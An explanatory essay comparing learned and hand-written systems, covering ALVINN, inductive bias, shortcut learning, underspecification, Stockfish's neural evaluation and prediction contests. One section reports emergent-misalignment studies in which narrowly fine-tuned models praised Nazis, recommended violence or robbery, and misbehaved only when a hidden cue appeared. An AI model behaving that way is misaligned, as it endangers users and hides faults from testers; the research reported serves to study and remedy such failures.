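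Language models also act on their own earlier outputs, since each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. DeepSeek's final training stage resembles DAgger because the specialist models labelled text that the model in training had written.

DAgger is easy to use when the expert is a program that can label thousands of situations on demand. With a real van, it would require letting an unfinished model drive, which is dangerous, and asking a person to say how they would steer without feeling the van respond. Pomerleau's altered images avoid the danger, but they leave out any errors he didn't anticipate, which DAgger would collect when the model made them.

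### One network or separate parts

For most road-following programs of ALVINN's time, a programmer decided which features of the image mattered, wrote detectors for them, and wrote a formula that turned their positions into a steering direction. One such program, VITS, subtracted the red part of a colour image from the blue, treated the largest bright region as road, and steered toward its middle. It reached 20 kilometres per hour on straight single-lane road.

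ALVINN replaced all three steps with one network, which helped on roads that did not look as a programmer might expect. One track was two wheel ruts with grass between and beside them. A program that looked for a single road-coloured shape could easily fail there, but ALVINN learned to steer by the position of the ruts. Pomerleau reports that ALVINN also drove the Carnegie Mellon vehicles four to six times as fast as the hand-written programs could, using the same computers, on the types of road those programs were designed for.

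Pomerleau also describes where hand-written programs had the advantage. If a road was identical to a familiar one but twice as wide, a programmer could tell the program to look for the same features in a different place, while ALVINN needed a new network. A network could also depend on something its developer had not noticed. After training on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, ALVINN drove well in that direction but swerved from edge to edge on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had learned to rely on the ditch. A hand-written program with separate steps would detect the ditch only if someone had written code to do so.

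ALVINN still relied on hand-written parts. A conventional controller converted the steering direction into motor movements, and a map program chose which way to go at intersections. Pomerleau also combined a road-following network with an obstacle-avoidance network, using a hand-written rule that gave the first control unless the second output a sharp turn.

In 1995 Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN for RALPH, which goes back to separate steps. The program samples the image, determines how the road curves, finds how far the vehicle is from the centre of its lane, and combines the last two results into a steering command (Pomerleau, 1995, *RALPH*). Todd Jochem, who worked with him, explains in Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995* that Pomerleau felt ALVINN's training speed and performance would keep it from driving well on every type of road in all weather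 and light. Within months, RALPH equalled ALVINN on local roads. RALPH's tests included a 2,850-mile drive from coast to coast (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996, *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering*). Jochem gives no measurements from a direct comparison, but Pomerleau evidently did not think that learning the whole task from a driver was always the better design.

### Driving and robotics today

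Developers still disagree about how much of the task one network should learn. Tesla claimed in 2024 that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving in cities. That number measures how much code Tesla removed, not how well the network drives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also relies heavily on learned networks. But it says that its system produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads as an intermediate step, and that a separate layer in the car checks the planned path.

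Supporters of a single network argue that a fixed list of objects and positions leaves things out. The list may record a pedestrian at the kerb but not that she is looking at her phone. When one network does everything, backpropagation can adjust its early layers to keep whatever helps the final decision. Supporters of separate parts reply that engineers can test each part, find out which one failed and impose written limits on the result. However, a rule that the car must stop at a red light works only if a learned part of the system detects the light.

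Neither design has prevented violations of simple traffic rules. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator began investigating Tesla's system after reports that cars had driven through red lights, though an investigation does not establish fault. Two months later, Waymo announced a software recall because its taxis had passed stopped school buses. These cases don't show which design is safer, because we would need comparable figures for distance, road type and human supervision.

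Behaviour cloning is a common way to teach robot arms tasks such as folding laundry. A person operates the arm remotely, and a network learns to produce the recorded movements from camera images and an instruction. Conventional controllers usually turn the network's outputs into motor currents. Many of these networks output a short sequence of movements at a time. With 50 movements per sequence, a task of 1,000 movements needs 20 decisions instead of 1,000. This gives the network fewer chances to make a mistake, but the arm reacts more slowly if an object slips.

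Some developers also collect corrections much as DAgger does. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained its robots on demonstrations, on rewards, and on corrections made by people who stepped in when the robots went wrong. In this version, the person takes control and shows the recovery, which is easier than naming the right action while the robot carries on with the wrong one.

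## What does a system learn beyond its examples?

ALVINN learned to steer by a ditch because the ditch was always on the right during training. The driver's labels fitted that rule as well as the rule of following the road. Whenever a training set leaves some inputs unlabelled, more than one rule fits its labels.

Suppose an email filter looks at three yes-or-no features: whether a message contains a prize word, whether it contains a link, and whether the sender is in the user's address book. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. A filter gives each kind one of two verdicts, so 2⁸ = 256 different filters are possible. The user labels five of the eight kinds:

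| Prize word | Link | Known sender | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | spam |
| yes | no | no | spam |
| no | yes | no | not spam |
| no | no | yes | not spam |
| yes | yes | yes | not spam |

Eight of the 256 filters match all five labels, because a filter can still give either answer for each of the three unlabelled kinds of message. For each of those kinds, four of the eight filters answer "spam" and four answer "not spam". If the user labelled two more kinds, two filters would remain, and they would give opposite answers for the last kind. The labels alone never provide a reason to prefer either answer for a kind that the user has not labelled.

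A learning method must therefore prefer some functions to others for reasons that do not come from the examples. Researchers call this preference the method's inductive bias. For instance, the developer might allow only rules that join conditions with "and". Such a rule can require each of the three features to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. Only one of them fits all five labels. It marks a message as spam if the message has a prize word and the sender is unknown, so it classifies all three unlabelled kinds of message as not spam.

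This answer comes partly from the labels and partly from the restriction, and the restriction may be wrong. The bank mail filter had to catch messages with exactly one of two signs. That is not an "and" rule, so no amount of labelled mail would lead this developer to it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe this in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* as the lesson of the "no free lunch" theorems: every learning method needs an inductive bias, and any such bias suits some problems and not others.

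### How many examples are enough?

If the developer restricts the rules in advance, a short calculation shows how many examples are enough. Let |H| be the number of allowed rules, and call a rule bad if it gets more than a share ε of new cases wrong. A bad rule gets one labelled example right with a probability below 1 − ε. The probability that it gets m independent examples right is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is itself no more than e^(−εm). The probability that any bad rule in the class fits all m examples is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm). To keep this below a small number δ, the developer needs

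m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With ten features instead of three, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 "and" rules. For an error of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or 140 examples. Ten features allow 1,024 kinds of message, so the user can leave most of them unlabelled and still trust a rule that fits the labelled ones.

The calculation assumes that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. If the user labels her office mail and then runs the filter on her private mail, the guarantee no longer holds. A difference between the training cases and the cases in use is called distribution shift. In control tasks such as driving, a system can cause this shift through its own mistakes.

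The derivation does not depend on what the rules look like. A list of 59,049 very complicated rules would need the same 140 examples, although probably none of the rules would fit them. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorem links good generalisation to a small class of rules, whether or not the rules are simple. However, a smaller class is more likely to contain no good rule.

The formula gives absurdly large numbers for neural networks. The Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had 60 million weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the class contains 2 to the power of 1.92 billion settings, and the formula gives about 13 billion examples. The network was trained on about 1.28 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of that. The formula gives a number that is sufficient for any source of data, and fewer examples may be enough for a particular one, so the network's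 success doesn't contradict it. But the formula doesn't explain that success.

### Networks can memorise random labels

One possible explanation is that training reaches only a small part of this enormous class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table shows their results for networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

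| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1.74 million | real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised all the random labels but learned nothing general from them, since guessing among ten categories also gives 10%. Training took only slightly longer than with the real labels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned to reproduce 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

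The networks fit the random labels, which suggests that training can reach more than a small class of functions. The measures against overfitting do not explain the difference either. When trained on real labels with random cropping and shrinking weights, Inception scored 89.05% on the test set, only about 3 points more than without these measures.

The table also shows that the form of a network affects how well it does on new images. The two networks have about the same number of weights and both fit the real labels perfectly, but their test scores differ by 33 points. The convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, and this built-in assumption suits photographs.

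A network can memorise random labels and still learn something useful. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label and still learned from the correct ones, though their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks trained on purely random labels learn something about the images. This can help them when they later train on real labels, but it can also hurt because their last layers have become specialised.

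### Which function does training prefer?

Many settings of the weights fit the examples, and training selects one of them. For example, a model might compute w1·x1 + w2·x2 and have a single training example, with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and the label 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at (1, 2), because every gradient is a multiple of the input, which keeps w2 at twice w1. This solution also has the smallest sum of squares, 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). The loss has no term that favours small weights, but gradient descent from zero still finds the smallest ones that fit. This affects predictions on new cases. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the weights (1, 2) predict 1 and the weights (5, 0) predict 5.

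Zhang and colleagues suggested that a similar hidden preference might help large networks to generalise. Statisticians expected test error to fall and then rise as a model grows and begins to overfit. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that, in several kinds of model, the error falls again once the model is well past the size at which it can fit every example, a pattern they called double descent. Their explanation is that a larger model can represent smoother functions that fit all the examples, and that training tends to find them. Critics replied in 2023 that, for some of these methods, the second descent disappears when size is measured by the effective number of parameters, but they did not examine deep networks.

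In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson, and separately Chris Mingard and colleagues, argued that neural networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions, and that this bias amounts to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute the link to Occam's razor. Older theorems show that choosing from a small class of functions protects against overfitting, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem showing that an individual function generalises better because it is smooth or has a short description. In their view, calling such functions "simple" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

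They add that what counts as simple depends on how one describes the problem. The model with two weights shows this too. If x2 is a length, recording it in millimetres instead of centimetres changes the training example to x1 = 1, x2 = 20. Gradient descent from zero then gives weights of about 0.012 and 0.249. The prediction for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 falls from 1 to 0.012, although the object is the same.

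Some newer bounds give useful numbers for individual networks, based on how far a trained network can be compressed. But these bounds are tight only when networks that compress well also fit the data, which again depends on the data. The random-label experiment supports the critics. The network and its preferences were the same with real and random labels, so the preferences can have helped only because they suited real photographs with real labels. Why they suit so many kinds of data is still unknown. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the way people collect and organise datasets may be part of the reason.

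### Shortcuts

Sometimes these preferences lead a system to the wrong rule. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data but is not what the designer meant to teach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many failures of deep learning come from learning shortcuts, and that this may also be common in animals and students.

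In a 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered photographs so that shape and texture belonged to different categories, for example a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22% of the time. The researchers then retrained the same kind of network on copies of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. This kind of network could use shape all along, but texture was enough to label the original examples. Cats with elephant skin don't exist, so these figures measure how much the network relies on shape or texture, not how often it is wrong in practice. Backgrounds can have a similar effect, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022)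 cites work in which a network's prediction for the same object changed with the object's surroundings.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers measured performance as the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

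A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every one from the Institutes would have scored 0.861, and the researchers showed that a network can identify an X-ray's hospital system with over 99.9% accuracy. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the score fell to 0.815. Some of this drop may have come from differences in the patients or in how each hospital labelled its images. Indiana also had few cases of pneumonia, which makes its score less certain.

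A study of skin cancer comes closer to isolating a single cue. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink before photographing them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Julia Winkler and colleagues on a network that relied on these marks. Winkler's group tested the network on images of the same 107 harmless moles with and without ink. It wrongly flagged 17 without the ink and 58 with it.

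As with ImageNet's labelling conventions, a test set from the same source would not reveal this problem, because the ink reflects the judgement of a doctor who may have known more than the photograph shows. For a similar reason, a model trained on hospital records learned to predict a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such shortcuts from what they call underspecification. In the ink example, the shortcut improves the test score, so we expect most training runs to learn it. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that have nearly the same test score but behave differently outside the test. An arbitrary detail such as the random starting weights may then determine which model the developer gets.

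Suppose a model for recognising cows has two features, one for a cow's shape and one for grass, each with a value of +1 (present) or −1 (absent). In all the labelled photographs, cows stand on grass and nothing else does. The model computes z = w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 is the shape and x2 the grass, and answers "cow" if z is positive. The two features always have the same value in training, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays where it started. Two runs that stop when the weights add up to 3 might end like this:

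| Starting weights | Final weights | z for a cow on grass | z for a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and −0.4 | 1.9 and 1.1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 and 0.4 | 1.1 and 1.9 | 3 | −0.8 |

Both models classify every image correctly, with identical probabilities, in any test set where the cows stand on grass. Only the first recognises a cow on a beach. A few photographs of cows on beaches would help, but more photographs of cows on grass would not.

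D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and electronic health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and then stress-tested them. Some stress tests compare results across groups, such as people with different skin types. Others use data from a different source, such as another camera, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. In every area, they found models that performed equally well on the ordinary test set but differently on stress tests.

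If a model stops using the ink, its score on the original test set will probably fall. But an underspecified procedure may already be able to produce a model that behaves correctly and scores equally well, so the developer has to select that model.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuned language models can surprise their developers in stranger ways, because they have already learned so much before they see the new examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. In reply to questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and recommended violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human interests or values.

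According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley's group reported misaligned answers to 20% of prompts on eight questions it had selected for interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the safer estimate.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two control conditions that helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The answers in the second control also contained insecure code, so the code cannot have been the whole cause. Unlike the answers that produced the effect, these did not deceive the user.

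#### Replications

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. A version trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced misalignment, so the effect does not depend on copying demonstrations.

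Other groups have found similar results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35.00% across several models and fields, with few misaligned answers after training on good data. Most such experiments use text that a language model wrote, and that text might carry traces of misbehaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also used two sets of chemistry answers that people had posted online. Both sets produced broad misalignment, and the answers with the most downvotes produced more.

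Insecure code has a less consistent effect on other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code to remove the effect of fine-tuning in general. Only two models were significantly worse in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three more were worse in one run.

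This size limit probably applies to insecure code, not to narrow fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model of that size with risky financial advice (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026).

Measured rates of misbehaviour also depend on the questions and on the model that grades the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied one procedure to 8 models and 13 training sets. It used 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the training sets, the study also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and these controls showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same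 overall rate could still misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage leaves out much of what training changed.

#### Why it happens

The training examples fit at least two rules: write insecure code when someone asks for code, or act maliciously towards everyone. Every request in the training set is about code, so the labels cannot separate these two rules, and something else must favour the broader one.

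Wang and colleagues propose that the model already contains "personas", or characters, learned from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious persona makes insecure code more likely and so lowers the loss, but it also makes the persona's other behaviours more likely. The researchers split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and found one that responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. This is good evidence that the feature has a causal role, but it does not explain why gradient descent strengthens the persona when a narrower change would also fit the examples.

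Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment by weakening earlier safety training, but this can't be the whole explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more, as we would expect if safety training were being weakened. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

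Others emphasise the intention the examples imply, which would explain why code for teaching seemed harmless. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because the evidence for each account comes from different models, data and training methods.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not significantly worse aligned than its control. Developers still have to test for misalignment to know when to stop.

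Further training on good examples also appeared to work well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery in a smaller model, after 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Their result comes from different training data and does not refute Wang's, but it shows that a superficial difference between two datasets can easily be mistaken for a change in a model's values.

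These remedies face a more serious objection. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed harmful examples with good ones and tested the resulting models on ordinary questions, then again with a cue from the harmful data. One set of models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o.

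| Training data | Ordinary questions | Cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | "bored on a fishing trip" instead of "a road trip" | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | below 0.4% | instruction to answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | below 0.4% | instruction to answer as a Python string | 25.0% |

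Even the last model looked safe on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good chat answers. These models too could pass the ordinary test and still misbehave when a question contained cues related to code. Good chat answers are consistent both with behaving well everywhere and with behaving well only in chats, so the labels again don't determine which behaviour a model learns.

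The same study weakens one of the original controls. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, seemed unaffected by training on insecure code meant for teaching, but it gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

Developers can also add an instruction to each training example that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to obey a request rather than to deceive. This method, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3% in one model that Schreiber and Goldstein cite. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, however, the instruction became a cue for misalignment, and so did similar instructions with the opposite meaning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions a study of other behaviours in which the method made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request.

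### How written rules fail on unforeseen cases

Written rules also apply to cases their writers never considered, as when the spam rule x1 > x2 was applied to the school raffle. In both kinds of system, a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

But the difficulty with the written rule is only in thinking of the raffle. Anyone who does can work out how the rule will treat such a message before one arrives, and two programmers who implement the same rule will get the same result. With the two cow models, a developer who has thought of the beach still has to run each model to find out what it will do, and a third trained model might give another answer.

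The damage from a bad rule also tends to spread through the connections that programmers made. If someone adds an insecure login page to a payroll program, the program still withholds the correct tax, unless the two parts share code or data. The rules in a large set such as MYCIN's interact, but a programmer can trace the effects from rule to rule. By contrast, a person reading 6,000 training examples of insecure Python would find no connection to bank robbery.

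Written rules can also fail by giving no answer. MYCIN reached no conclusion if none of its rules applied. The Toronto network divides a total probability of 1 among its 1,000 categories for every image, so it can recognise a dog in a pose that no training photograph showed, but it will also assign a chest X-ray to one of those categories.

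## Which works better when both are tried on the same task?

Hand-written and learned systems are rarely compared fairly, because they usually differ in other ways too. The road-following programs ran on different computers or different roads, and the 2012 image contest compared whole systems from different teams. The chess program Stockfish offers a cleaner comparison. In August 2020 its developers replaced the hand-written part that scores positions with a neural network, kept the same method of searching for moves, and played 100,000 games between the two versions.

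### The hand-written score

Stockfish picks a move by searching. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, and scores the positions at the end of these lines. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that can't affect the choice. Few searches reach the end of the game, so the quality of the chosen move depends heavily on how accurate the scores are.

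Until 2020 the score was a sum of terms that people had chosen, like the email filter's weighted sum but with much better features. The University of Vermont reproduces the middlegame code, which adds up terms for the value of the pieces, their placement, the pawns, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats, passed pawns, space and the safety of the king. For nearly every term, the program subtracts Black's value from White's. If White is a pawn ahead (1.0), has less space (−0.2) and has a safer king (0.3), those terms add up to 1.1.

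The developers had also tuned the sum carefully, which made it a strong baseline for the network. Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2* describes many contributions to the program as small changes to the weights that each made it slightly stronger.

### Learning from a search

Programmers first developed this type of network, NNUE, for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, a programmer known as Nodchip built it into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. In Stockfish 14, according to the wiki, the network had one input for each combination of the king's square, a type of piece and that piece's square, or 64 × 11 × 64 = 45,056 for each side. At most 32 of these are on at once, and none represents an idea such as mobility or safety. When a knight moves, one input turns off and another turns on, so the program can update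 the first layer's sums by subtracting one set of weights and adding another.

The Stockfish project trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", so each label was the score a search produced by looking some moves ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that these scores came from an earlier Stockfish that relied on human chess knowledge.

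The network could beat the hand-written score it learned from because the labels also contained the results of the search. Suppose the two sides have equal material, and White's knight can jump to a square where it attacks Black's king and a rook at once. A score that only counts material gives 0. A search finds that after the knight jumps and the king steps aside, the knight can take the rook for nothing. That leaves White about five pawns ahead, so the label is +5. After training on many such positions, a network can give roughly +5 without looking ahead.

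Stockfish then uses this network to score the positions at the end of its own search. If the search covers ten moves and the network's estimate is as good as searching another four, the program should play somewhat like one that searches fourteen moves with the old score. This is optimistic, since the network only approximates what a search would find. Training also averages out some mistakes in the labels, because a label that is too high and one that is too low for a similar position push the weights in opposite directions.

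### 100,000 games

The network takes longer to compute than the old sum, which cuts search speed by about half according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Both versions had the same amount of time in the tests, so the version with the network had to win while examining fewer positions.

| Time for each side | Threads | Games | Network won | Drawn | Network lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
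| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | +92.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | +89.5 ± 2.0 |

Elo is the usual rating scale in chess. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With D = 92.8, E is 0.630. The game counts give the same result, since (24,193 + 27,264/2) / 60,000 = 0.630. The second test comes to 0.626. The margin of about 2 Elo points corresponds to only 0.3 percentage points, so luck can't explain the result. Draws hide part of the difference: of the games that someone won, the network took 74% in the first test and 83% in the second.

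The developers added that the size of the gap depended somewhat on the hardware.

### What became of the written score

The developers kept the old code through five releases, hoping to find ideas in it for new network inputs or a better search. They found none, and removed it in 2023. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, it made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code and was by then used only to score positions quickly when one side was so far ahead in material that accuracy hardly mattered. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's strength by about 2 Elo points, an expected score of 49.7% instead of 50%. The developers accepted this loss so that nobody would have to maintain the code. The first release without it, Stockfish 16.1, used a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide.

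In 2026, Stockfish 18 brought back hand-designed chess knowledge, this time in the network's inputs. *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv10 with Threat Inputs and net nn-49c1193b131c.nnue* (sscg13, 2025) defines these "threat inputs" as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second, such as "white knight on f3, black pawn on e5". The hand-written score also had a term for threats, with weights set by people. People still choose the kind of feature, but training now determines how much each pair is worth. A network could in principle work out threats from the positions of the pieces, but this one has to be small enough to run many millions of times a second and probably has little capacity to spare.

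The same release used networks trained on over 100 billion positions, with labels from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. It was up to 46 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 17, which corresponds to an expected score of 56.6% against it. The developers had also improved the search, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the threat inputs.

Some of the inputs were unnecessary. sscg13 (2026), in *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv11 and net nn-3dd094f3dfcf.nnue*, removed the inputs for attacks on a king. This saved 13 megabytes, and the program passed two tests for lost strength. Stockfish 19 removed more redundant threat inputs and the small second network, and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Its developers used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions, and they report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

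People still write the search. In version 18, the search corrects the network's scores during a game, using patterns it has come across. The 2020 tests show that learning was better for scoring positions, but they do not show whether it could do the searching.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make a program play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell into. The program plays whichever legal move the network rates highest.

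The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that was not in the training set. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap: people resign lost games that a program would play on, programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

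They also ran a tournament. Its ratings apply only within the tournament.

| Player | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's labels | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, position-scoring network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, position-scoring network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
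| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The trained network is 412 points behind the program that labelled its examples, so its expected score against that program is about 9%. Unlike Stockfish's own network, it has no search to make up for its errors. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, gains 478 points when it searches with its networks, and Leela gains 440. In both programs, human-designed search adds far more than the 90 points that Stockfish gained from its network in 2020.

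The network also had help in two situations. Its only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers wrote a check for that. When several moves all looked certain to win, the network sometimes switched between them without finishing the game, so in such positions the program played the move Stockfish chose.

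The choice of labels also matters. A smaller network solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on the value of every legal move, but 65.7% when trained by behaviour cloning, with Stockfish's best move as the only label for each position. Most of this difference seems to come from the number of labels, since a position has about 30 legal moves but only one is labelled as best.

Later networks play better without search than earlier ones. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, shows positions in which the team's networks detect a trapped piece or an unbreakable defence that the best search-based programs miss. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks beat theirs at a similar size and with less computation, because of adaptations designed for chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies another Leela network,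 which won all five games it played without search against one human player rated above 2100. Five wins against one player well below grandmaster level are weak evidence that it plays at grandmaster level.

### Predicting how lives turn out

Chess suits learning unusually well, because a computer can label as many positions as anyone wants. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) organised a contest, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, on a problem where nobody can generate more examples. Social scientists had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday. They had to predict six outcomes for when the child was fifteen, including school grades, material hardship and eviction.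 The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and kept back the rest. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning methods built for accuracy.

The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and giving every family the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is a modest achievement: √0.8 is 0.89, so the typical error was only 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everyone.

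A simple model did almost as well and beat many of the entries. It used four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The simple model still learned its weights from the data, so the comparison is between having a person pick the useful features and having the training procedure do it.

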